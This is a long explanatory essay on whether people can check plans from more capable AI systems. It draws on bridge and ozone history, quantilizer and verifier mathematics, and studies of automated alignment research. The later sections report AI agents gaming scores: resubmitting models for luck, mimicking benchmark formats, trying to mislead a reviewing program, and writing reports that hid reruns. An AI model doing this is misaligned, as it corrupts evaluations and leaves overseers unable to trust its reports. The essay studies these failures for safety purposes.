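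The cause is still disputed. In Arup's account, a small chance movement makes it more comfortable for people to walk in time with the deck, and the sway grows as more of them do so. The bridge became a textbook example of synchronisation. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue instead, in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, that the sway starts while people are still walking out of step, and that any synchronisation comes later.

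Suppose two people stand side by side on a deck, one on the left foot and the other on the right. The first pushes the deck to the left and the second pushes it equally hard to the right, so the forces cancel while the deck is still. Now the deck moves slightly to the left, carrying both feet with it. The first person's leg leans further and pushes harder to the left, while the second person's leg becomes more upright and pushes less to the right. The forces no longer cancel, and the difference pushes the deck further left, even though neither person has changed the timing of their steps.

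Belykh and his co-authors tested this idea with three computer models, adding up to 275 simulated walkers one at a time. In one model the walkers stepped at fixed times and could not synchronise, but the bridge still became unstable. In another they had a strong tendency to synchronise, but the large swaying began before they did. Close to 30 real bridges have also swayed under crowds, with little evidence that the people were in step. The most thorough study estimated that about 20% of a crowd walked in time with the deck. When crowds at a balloon festival filled the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded two kinds of sideways sway at once, neither at the average walking frequency.

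Igor Belykh had himself worked with the older explanation. In a 2016 paper with Jeter, he used one of the same models and concluded that walkers had to fall into step before the sway could become large, though he cautioned that synchrony might not have started it. In the University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained*, he credits conversations with colleagues there for showing him "a different story". The new explanation is also uncertain, because a walker's effect on the sway depends on how people place their feet to keep their balance. Walkers who react to their speed relative to the deck can reduce the sway, while those who react to their speed relative to the ground add to it. Belykh and colleagues acknowledge that experimental evidence on this point is limited, though one study with a moving treadmill and virtual reality supports the second possibility.

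Specialists were still arguing about the mechanism more than twenty years after the bridge opened, even though they had full access to the bridge, its drawings and its crowds. The effect had also happened earlier on other bridges. A 1972 report described a German footbridge swaying under 300 to 400 people at its opening, and someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. A few researchers knew about the missing variable, but the design codes did not include it and most bridge engineers did not know about it.

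### Chlorofluorocarbons

In the 1920s, refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison people if they leaked. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for something safer. In 1928 they made dichlorodifluoromethane, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), or compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They understood the properties that matter in a kitchen, namely that the gas boils at a convenient temperature, does not burn, is hardly toxic and hardly reacts with anything. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated its low toxicity and non-flammability to an audience of chemists by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

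He was right about all of these properties. Manufacturers went on to use CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam. By the early 1970s, companies were making roughly 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common CFCs, and most of this eventually escaped into the air.

A gas that hardly reacts with anything also has no easy way of leaving the atmosphere. Rain does not wash CFCs out, and ordinary sunlight does not break them down. On a voyage to the Antarctic in 1971 and 1972, the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of one of them in the air all along the route. He saw no hazard in such small amounts. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually happen to the gas, and published their answer in 1974. Over the years it drifts up into the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the Earth's ozone. The ultraviolet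 light there is strong enough to split the molecules and release chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) can then take part in two reactions:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \to \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2,$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \to \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2.$$

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃), and the second releases the chlorine atom. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a large loss of ozone would harm people everywhere.

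CFCs harmed the ozone layer because of the same stability that made them safe in a kitchen. One leaking refrigerator had no noticeable effect on the layer, so no test on a refrigerator could have revealed the harm. Rowland and Molina's argument was itself made up of steps that chemists could check one by one, but it came 46 years after Midgley's team made the gas.

They had identified the right mechanism, but an important part was still missing. Over the next decade, estimates of the eventual loss ranged from about 2% to more than 16% of the world's ozone. Then in 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by about 40% since the early 1970s, which no model had predicted. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software marked them as possible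 errors.

The missing variable was the thin clouds that form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Reactions on the surfaces of their particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight breaks apart in spring. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed this in 1986, and measurements from aircraft supported it the next year. Experts had spent a decade looking for this kind of harm but had left out the variable that determined where it would be worst.

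### Yudkowsky's argument about plans that people cannot check

Lovelock and the engineers at Arup were trying to understand things people had made. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that understanding a plan becomes hopeless when it comes from a system much more capable than its readers. His list of dangers, "AGI Ruin", is on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, and four of its points concern checking. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and he mainly has in mind systems smarter than people.

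- Point 28: Such a system considers options that people would not think of, so they cannot mentally check all the possibilities or foresee all the consequences.
- Point 29: Its outputs pass through the real world, which people only partly understand, before they have their final effects. Inspecting the output therefore cannot show whether those effects will be good.
- Point 30: If an act is beyond people's present abilities, the system's plan for it must use something about the world that they don't know. They cannot then use their own knowledge to work out all the results.
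- Point 36: If someone had shown people in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner, they would not have understood why cold air came out, because the design relies on physical laws they did not know.

He is mainly concerned with what he calls a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. In his view, any output that people could fully check would be too weak to be pivotal. He would accept a system that performed such an act with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for certainty.

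The argument is weakest at point 30. Yudkowsky notes that the system knows at least one thing people did not, which is that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want. But people can often check an answer they didn't know in advance, as factoring and formal proofs show. Checking fails only when a plan depends on facts that the reader doesn't know and cannot easily confirm. Yudkowsky needs this stronger condition to hold for every plan that is powerful enough.

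The air conditioner meets the stronger condition, but it also shows that understanding isn't always necessary to check that something works. People in the thirteenth century could have switched the machine on and felt the cold air. But if it used a CFC refrigerant, this test would not have revealed that the refrigerant would thin the ozone layer. Millions of people in the twentieth century found that their air conditioners worked, and that didn't reveal the damage either. A trial shows whether a plan has its intended effect, but other effects may appear somewhere else, or decades later.

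The bridge and the refrigerant also came from people who wanted them to be safe. Yudkowsky adds that no one could guarantee the effects of a plan written by someone as clever as they are who was trying to deceive them. A system that deliberately searched for plans with hidden harms, or for flaws in people's checks, would make a plan's effects harder to predict than those of the bridge or the refrigerant.

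### Christiano's reply

In a 2022 reply, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Yudkowsky was probably wrong about checking, because in almost every field of research and development people find it much easier to judge good work than to produce it. He also rejected the idea that safety must depend on one pivotal act. He argued that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risks, and that people could examine each one.

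Both histories include examples that support his view. Arup needed months of tests to find its formula, but any bridge designer can now apply it in a minute. Nobody put together the argument about CFCs and ozone for 46 years, but other chemists could start testing its steps as soon as Rowland and Molina published it.

The same histories show where the reply is weaker. It was easy to judge whether Midgley's gas cooled a refrigerator, but judging whether it was safe required a discovery at least as original as the gas itself. Judging is easier than producing when the judge knows which properties to look for. To judge whether a plan has any serious bad effect, however, the judge must search for effects that nobody has named. That search is also creative work, and it can miss effects that exist.

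Much of the judging that Christiano has in mind also happens after someone has tried the work, as when engineers test a prototype or chemists repeat an experiment. Yudkowsky's claim is about judging a plan before anyone carries it out. One could accept that experts are good at recognising successful work and still doubt that they can tell from a plan's description whether it will succeed.

### Margins and tests

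Engineers rarely claim to foresee everything a structure will do. They design for larger loads than they expect, and they test. The repair of the Millennium Bridge shows how this leaves room for some ignorance. Arup had seen crowds of up to about 1.5 people per square metre on the opening day, and designed the dampers for 2. The tests had shown that the sideways forces decrease above about 1.8 people per square metre, because people no longer have room to walk normally. The design required damping of more than 20% for the slowest sideways movement of the central span. Dallard and colleagues tested a few dampers on the bridge before installing the rest, and those few performed as predicted.

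If the 2021 reanalysis is correct, Arup misunderstood how the swaying began when it repaired the bridge. The repair still worked because it relied on the measured relation between force and velocity, which holds under either explanation. This is evidence that people can safely use something before they understand why it works.

The mistake would matter more for a different bridge. If swaying requires people to walk in time with the deck, a bridge that swings only 0.4 times a second should be safe, since few people would slow their steps that much. A designer could save money by leaving out the dampers. Belykh and colleagues warn that this would be dangerous, because on their account people can set such a bridge swaying without changing their pace. A test supports conclusions about the structure and loads tested. Applying those conclusions to a new design requires a theory, which may be wrong.

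A margin also protects only against the danger it addresses. The bridge behaved well vertically on its opening day but still moved sideways. In 2016, sixteen years after the opening in London, Belykh and colleagues noted that the American design guide still gave no method for modelling a crowd that responds to the bridge. During the repair, Arup had no evidence that crowds could cause a similar vertical effect, but it also installed dampers for that because other researchers believed they had some evidence.

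The record also depends on failures being small enough to learn from. Damage at the Millennium Bridge was limited because people stopped walking when the deck moved too much. In 1850 a suspension bridge at Angers, France, collapsed under a battalion of soldiers, killing 226 of them. In 2010 the swaying of a crowded bridge in Cambodia started a panic, and 456 people died in the stampede. Engineers could study these disasters and build better bridges afterwards, but the long delay before their codes covered sideways swaying shows that they do not always learn quickly from a visible failure.

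### The premises each side needs

Yudkowsky's conclusion requires three premises beyond the fact that people cannot foresee every consequence of a plan. The first is that the AI systems that matter will act on the open world in ways too large to divide into parts that people can check. The second is that their plans will rely on facts that people cannot confirm beforehand. The third is that people will not be able to recover from the first serious failure, and he regards this as the source of nearly all the danger. He accepts that people would eventually find methods that work if they had unlimited attempts, so evidence that engineers learn from failures doesn't refute him.

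Christiano's position depends on people getting enough useful work in forms they can judge before anyone deploys a system whose failure would be catastrophic. The faults in that work must also be ones that judges look for or can notice in a trial. A mathematical proof easily meets these conditions, but it is less clear that a new alignment method does, because its most important fault might be that it stops working on a more capable system than the one it was tested on.

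Margins and staged trials work only if people know which quantity needs the margin and harm appears while the trial is still small. A bridge can meet these conditions if someone thinks to send a large enough crowd across it. For CFCs, even a careful trial in one city would have found nothing, because the effect depended on worldwide emissions and took years to develop. Governments agreed in 1987 to reduce production, but scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

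## Searching for a result that passes an imperfect check

Arup had one bridge to test, but an AI system can propose millions of designs or plans, so people need a way to discard nearly all of them before any trial begins. Outside formal mathematics, the available checkers make mistakes. An expert reviewer may overlook a flaw, a simulation may leave out a variable, and a language model may approve a plan because it is well written. How much these mistakes matter depends on how rare good results are and how hard the system searches for something that passes.

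### The share of accepted candidates that are bad

Call each proposed composite a *candidate*, and suppose that each candidate is either good or bad. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are good, and $s$ the share of good candidates that the checker accepts. The *false acceptance rate*, $e$, is the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Out of $N$ candidates, the checker accepts $psN$ good ones and $(1-p)eN$ bad ones. The share of accepted candidates that are bad is therefore

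$$\frac{(1-p)e}{ps + (1-p)e}.$$

Suppose a checker accepts every good candidate and one in every thousand bad ones. If half the candidates are good, only 0.1% of those it accepts are bad. If one candidate in a million is good, 99.9% of those it accepts are bad. The table shows what happens to a billion candidates when 1,000 of them are good.

| False acceptance rate | Bad candidates accepted | Share of acceptances that are bad |
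|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | about 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| $10^{-6}$ | about 1,000 | 50% |
| $10^{-9}$ | about 1 | 0.1% |

So $e$ has to be well below $ps$. If good candidates become ten times rarer, the false acceptance rate must fall about tenfold to keep the accepted results equally reliable. A better source of candidates also helps. If a model's suggestions are good once in a hundred times instead of once in a million, only 9% of the results accepted by the checker with $e = 10^{-3}$ are bad.

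It is hard to show that a checker's false acceptance rate is very low. Suppose testers give it $n$ randomly chosen bad candidates and it rejects them all. If its true rate is $e$, the probability of this result is $(1-e)^n$, which is about 5% when $n = 3/e$. The testers can be 95% confident only that $e$ is below about $3/n$. To support a rate of $10^{-9}$, they would need three billion known bad candidates. No one could collect that many plans for a bridge or a new refrigerant and independently confirm that each was bad.

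### Checking the same candidate again

Repeated checks can lower the false acceptance rate. If three checks each wrongly accept a bad candidate with probability $10^{-3}$, and their errors are independent, all three accept it with probability $10^{-9}$. If instead the checker always misses one kind of flaw, which one bad candidate in a thousand contains, its false acceptance rate is again $10^{-3}$, but repeating the check doesn't lower it, because each repetition accepts the same bad candidates.

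Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, bounds the error of a majority vote over independent runs of a randomized check. If the check accepts right answers at least two thirds of the time and wrong ones at most one third of the time, the majority verdict of $N$ runs is wrong with probability at most $\exp(-N/18)$, so 375 runs bring the error below one in a billion. Lu warns that this bound does not cover correlated calls to an AI judge, and that repeated agreement does not show that the judge is sound.

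Asking for a new answer each time is a different procedure. Suppose a problem is beyond a system's ability, so that all its candidates are bad, and a checker with $e = 10^{-3}$ examines each one once. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If a check wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 bad results, the chance that at least one passes after 5,000 independent bad attempts is more than 99%. A system that keeps trying until something passes will therefore almost always produce a result, even when there was nothing good to find.

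### Why optimising for acceptance is worse than sampling

So far the candidates have been random draws from one source. A system that optimises for acceptance changes which candidates reach the checker, so a false acceptance rate measured on random candidates no longer applies.

Suppose a checker scores plans from 0 to 100, and good plans score about 90. Nearly all bad plans score below 50, but one plan in a million is bad and scores 100 because of a flaw in the scoring. Someone who draws 1,000 plans at random and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 0.1% chance of drawing such a plan. A search that finds the highest score among all possible plans always returns one. A system that sees its scores can move towards these flawed plans without trying every plan.

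Machine learning has many small examples of searches that exploit an imperfect check. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximizing its score. It drove in a small circle, collecting the same bonus repeatedly, and never finished the race. A random sample of routes would rarely have included that circle. In another project, simulated creatures that evolved to move as fast as possible grew large legs and fell over.

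*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they select strongly for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms, which tend to appear one after another as the search gets stronger. In the mildest form, selection favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. The last to appear is manipulation, in which an agent deliberately makes the measure misleading. Manipulation is hard to observe in a weak search because an adversary may wait until after the test to act, and a search may produce an adversary of its own only when it is powerful enough. A checker's good record under a weak search is therefore limited evidence of its reliability under even a slightly stronger one.

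### The quantilizer bound

One response is to limit how hard a system optimises. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The method starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. A *quantilizer* ranks these actions by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the best. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the top 10%.

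Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off now have probability zero. Those above it share the whole probability in their original proportions, so each becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before. An action exactly at the cut-off may gain less. For every action,

$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

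Let $h(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

The expected harm rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful, or why the ranking might favour them. If an action drawn from the trusted distribution causes a disaster with probability $10^{-9}$, a quantilizer with $q = 10^{-6}$ causes one with probability at most

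$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-6}} = 10^{-3}.$$

This allows for the worst case, in which every disastrous action is in the top millionth of the ranking. If the ranking were unrelated to the danger, the risk would stay at $10^{-9}$. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected value.

The bound weakens as the wanted result becomes rarer. Suppose fewer than one in $10^9$ of the trusted actions are good enough. To pick one of them reliably, the quantilizer needs a $q$ below $10^{-9}$, and the bound on the probability of disaster then exceeds 1, so it provides no information. The 50-step composites counted at the start had probabilities of about $10^{-65}$ each. Many of them may do the same job, but their combined probability would have to be above $10^{-9}$ for the bound to help. People hope a superhuman system will find results that they would almost never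 produce themselves, and the bound gives the least protection for those.

Using a quantilizer for each step of a plan doesn't avoid this difficulty. If the system picks from the better half of the options at every step, the factor by which risk could increase doubles each time. After 30 steps it is $2^{30}$, or just over a billion, so a base risk of $10^{-9}$ for the whole plan could become a certainty. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

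The method also needs a trustworthy distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. Even if the distribution consisted of actions that careful people had taken, supporting a base risk of $10^{-9}$ would require about three billion such actions without a disaster. The proof also assumes that harm is never negative. Carey considers hidden effects that can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. A few great benefits may then balance a few great harms in the trusted distribution, and picking from the top may keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case, only imitating the trusted distribution exactly has a guarantee.

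Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to stay up and move forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned forwards. The system that maximized the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three tasks. They clearly did better than plain imitation only in the robot task, and only at $q = 0.01$. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also considers limiting optimisation, but expects the method to lose too much performance to be worthwhile.

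### What a sound checker adds

A sound checker never accepts a candidate that fails the stated condition, so $e = 0$. The share of bad acceptances is then

$$\frac{(1-p) \times 0}{ps + (1-p) \times 0} = 0$$

whenever the checker accepts anything at all. People no longer need to know how rare good candidates are, and they don't need a trusted distribution. The system can search as hard as it likes, even if it is trying to deceive them, because no bad candidate can pass.

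An experiment by Lu shows how much a checker's feedback can shorten a search. The candidates were small programs that combined eight true-or-false inputs using "and", "or" and "exclusive or". The checker compared each program with the complete table of correct outputs and, if the program was wrong, returned an input that showed the mistake. A blind search needed 1,094 checks on average to find the right program. A search that skipped programs that failed on any input already returned needed about 10. Both found the right program for all 2,187 tables in the test. Because the checker used the complete table, only a correct program could pass. With an imperfect checker, this kind of feedback could have led the search to a wrong program that passed because of a flaw in the checking.

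A sound checker doesn't make good candidates more common. When $p$ is tiny, the system may spend its whole budget on rejected attempts, as AlphaProof Nexus did on most of the Erdős problems. A checker is also sound only relative to the stated condition, so an intensive search will exploit an incomplete specification just as it exploits a flawed score. Real checkers can have bugs too, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed, but once a bug is fixed, no later proof can pass because of it.

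### AI research with a score

AI research includes problems with a clear measure of success and problems that depend on expert judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten problems of the first kind, all alignment failures that public benchmarks already measured. An *alignment failure* is a way a model behaves contrary to what people want, such as deceiving them, agreeing with their mistakes or obeying instructions hidden in a document.

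For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and ran the training for about half an hour. A separate program scored the retrained model by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it had closed. The agents could see all the scores and build on each other's methods.

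This is a strong search against an imperfect check, and the researchers took several precautions. An agent's combined score dropped to zero unless it improved all of its three to five benchmarks. The agent never saw the test questions, and it could not win by damaging the model's general abilities. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for agreeing with users' mistakes, to 96%, for exploiting a flawed goal. On the hidden benchmarks, the top method for each failure beat the original model in all ten cases. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always helped in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

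Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. The hidden benchmarks are better evidence that the methods work, because the agents could not use those scores to choose methods.

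The agents also looked for weaknesses in the check. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it built training data that imitated the format of the benchmark. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Some methods used more than one of these tactics. Resubmission was the only one that ever worked, and none of the flagged methods became a final result. The count includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

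A score can also fail to measure what researchers want to know. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact where this often happened, and where agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and people who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

### Inventing a training method

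The research group Epoch AI ran a harder test that also had a score. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

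Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from repeated runs, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods.

Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model during training). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both reports described useless mechanisms in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. They contained few outright false statements, but a reader who trusted them would have thought the agents had succeeded. Epoch's staff had to check every result themselves.

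The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, without acknowledging the source, and Fable 5.1 tried it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original; the method was still hard to get working, even with prior knowledge of it.

### Judging research without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge which AI safety experiments are worth running. Ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI system, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair a model has to pick the one that an expert preferred.

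The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the expert 60% of the time. The authors estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing, and the other models did no better than chance.

Such a judge would be a weak filter. Suppose one proposal in ten is good, and the judge is right 60% of the time on good and bad proposals alike. Then $p = 0.1$, $s = 0.6$ and $e = 0.4$, and 86% of the proposals it accepts are bad. If the judge is right 77% of the time, 73% of the proposals it accepts are bad. These figures are only illustrative, because choosing between two proposals is different from accepting or rejecting one.

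Experts' preferences are also a doubtful standard. When the researchers first scored the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and keeping only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about raised this to 68%. The final 77% also depends on keeping only pairs with a large difference in score. Baig and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to different expectations about how a technique would turn out or different views about which qualities matter most. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so a model could disagree with the experts and still be right. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and that the models had too few resources.

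### Explaining the different results

AI systems can fail even when a result is easy to check. Chen's agents had scores and succeeded, and the models in TASTE had none and nearly failed, but the agents in Epoch's test had a score and also failed. A score lets a system search, but there may be no good result within its reach. Chen's agents mostly adapted known methods. On the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the agents' methods followed one earlier approach. Epoch, by contrast, asked for something as useful as a successful new paper.

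The three studies also used different models, budgets and tasks, and TASTE tested the ability to judge ideas rather than produce them. None of them measured how often a bad result passes the check when nobody is looking for cheating. A more direct test would give the same agents the same problem twice, once with a reliable score and once with only a reviewer's opinion, and measure the results against a standard that neither the agents nor the reviewer had seen.

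The studies do support two narrower conclusions. Agents under pressure to raise a score will exploit random error in it, even when they recognise that the gain is not real. Hidden tests, several different measures and separate monitoring can keep the score meaningful enough for the search to produce something useful. Both conclusions depend on an existing benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have one.

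In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe even if no agent is trying to mislead them. The final judgement would combine many pieces of research whose uncertainties are related, because the agents share training data and methods and the people who review them share biases. They add that the combined judgement can be wrong even if each piece is correct, when reviewers misjudge how closely the uncertainties are related. For example, ten studies that depend on the same doubtful assumption may look like ten independent reasons for confidence.

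According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Experts therefore make the decisions that have no clear score. In TASTE, experts agreed about as often as they would have by tossing coins, until they talked to each other and set aside the judgements they were unsure of.

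## Proofs about a model of the world, and trials in the world itself

A benchmark score or an expert's opinion is not enough to establish what a plan will do once people carry it out. To learn more beforehand, engineers can either prove something about a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world or try the plan on a small scale and watch what happens.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to apply proof to AI systems that act in the world. It uses a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of part of the world that predicts the effects of actions, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. Within the model, a verifier either proves that the system's actions meet the specification or gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The verifier can check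 the actions the system proposes, so nobody has to understand the system itself.

Suppose a robot carries medicine along a hospital corridor, and the specification is that it must never touch a person while it is moving. The world model assumes that people walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, and that the robot needs half a second to stop and rolls half a metre in that time. A person can come 1 metre closer in half a second, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 1.5 metres while the robot stops. A robot that always brakes before the gap shrinks to 1.5 metres therefore meets the specification, and a kernel could check the proof.

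This model allows every path up to the speed limit rather than predicting where anyone will walk, and the proof covers all of those paths. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would probably be too complicated to inspect. The resulting robot is cautious, and will often stop for people who were about to step aside. The proof does not cover a nurse who runs at 5 metres per second, or a wet floor.

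Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that have been proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world, much as a theorem of arithmetic does. One system can combine these levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

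Their definition also requires the model to cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification, which is demanding in an open world.

Two of the 17 authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already made a bolder case in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread it with drones. Under the paper's proposal, the design program, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety.

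They doubt that neural networks could carry such proofs, and expect people to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case. An automated method converted the algorithm a network had learned for addition into Python code, and his team then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. Unlike "safe for humans", addition has an exact specification.

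### How much the proof is worth

Let $H$ be the event that a plan does harm, $M(H)$ its probability in the model, and $W(H)$ its probability in the real world. The proof establishes that $M(H) \leq \varepsilon$. Suppose also that the model and the world differ by at most $\delta$ in *total variation*, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$ between them. Then

$$W(H) \;\leq\; M(H) + \delta \;\leq\; \varepsilon + \delta.$$

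If $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-2}$, the real chance of harm is at most 0.010001, and the model's possible error accounts for 99.99% of that limit. A proof with $\varepsilon = 0$ would lower the limit only to 0.01, while a model ten times more accurate would lower it to about 0.001.

A similar sum applies to the hospital robot. Its $\varepsilon$ is 0, and its $\delta$ is the chance that an assumption fails, for example because someone runs or the floor is wet. If an assumption fails on one delivery in a thousand, the proof implies that the chance of a collision is at most one in a thousand per delivery.

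The sum $\varepsilon + \delta$ is a worst case, and the real risk is much lower if the model's errors mostly have nothing to do with harm. But $\delta$ has to hold for the particular plan to be carried out. A system that searches for plans with little predicted harm will tend to find ones whose harm the model underestimates, just as a strong search finds the flaws in any other imperfect check. An error measured on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to the error on the chosen plan.

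Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most a small probability of being wrong at each step. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a system proved safe for 1,000 steps will actually be safe for that long with probability at least $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. For 7,000 steps, the figure is about 50%.

Someone also has to find out how large $\delta$ is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which AI systems learned world models with a measurable error. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety. Errors can also enter through a system's observations, memory, or how it carries out its actions, and later updates can preserve them.

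Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, although an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can make complicated plans work reliably, and that this ability would show that accurate enough models are possible.

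The history of CFCs weakens this last argument, because Midgley's team needed to predict only how their gas would behave in a refrigerator. Predicting harm takes a wider model than reaching a goal does. And if the accurate model exists only inside a neural network, people may not be able to inspect it or prove anything about it.

### The dispute over harmless DNA

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that a guarantee about symbols differs from a guarantee about the world. For example, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered bugs in the software, not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so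 removing every software failure would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

His main example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the person's whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements to start from. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole brain at the same level of detail would fill about 1.4 billion terabytes.

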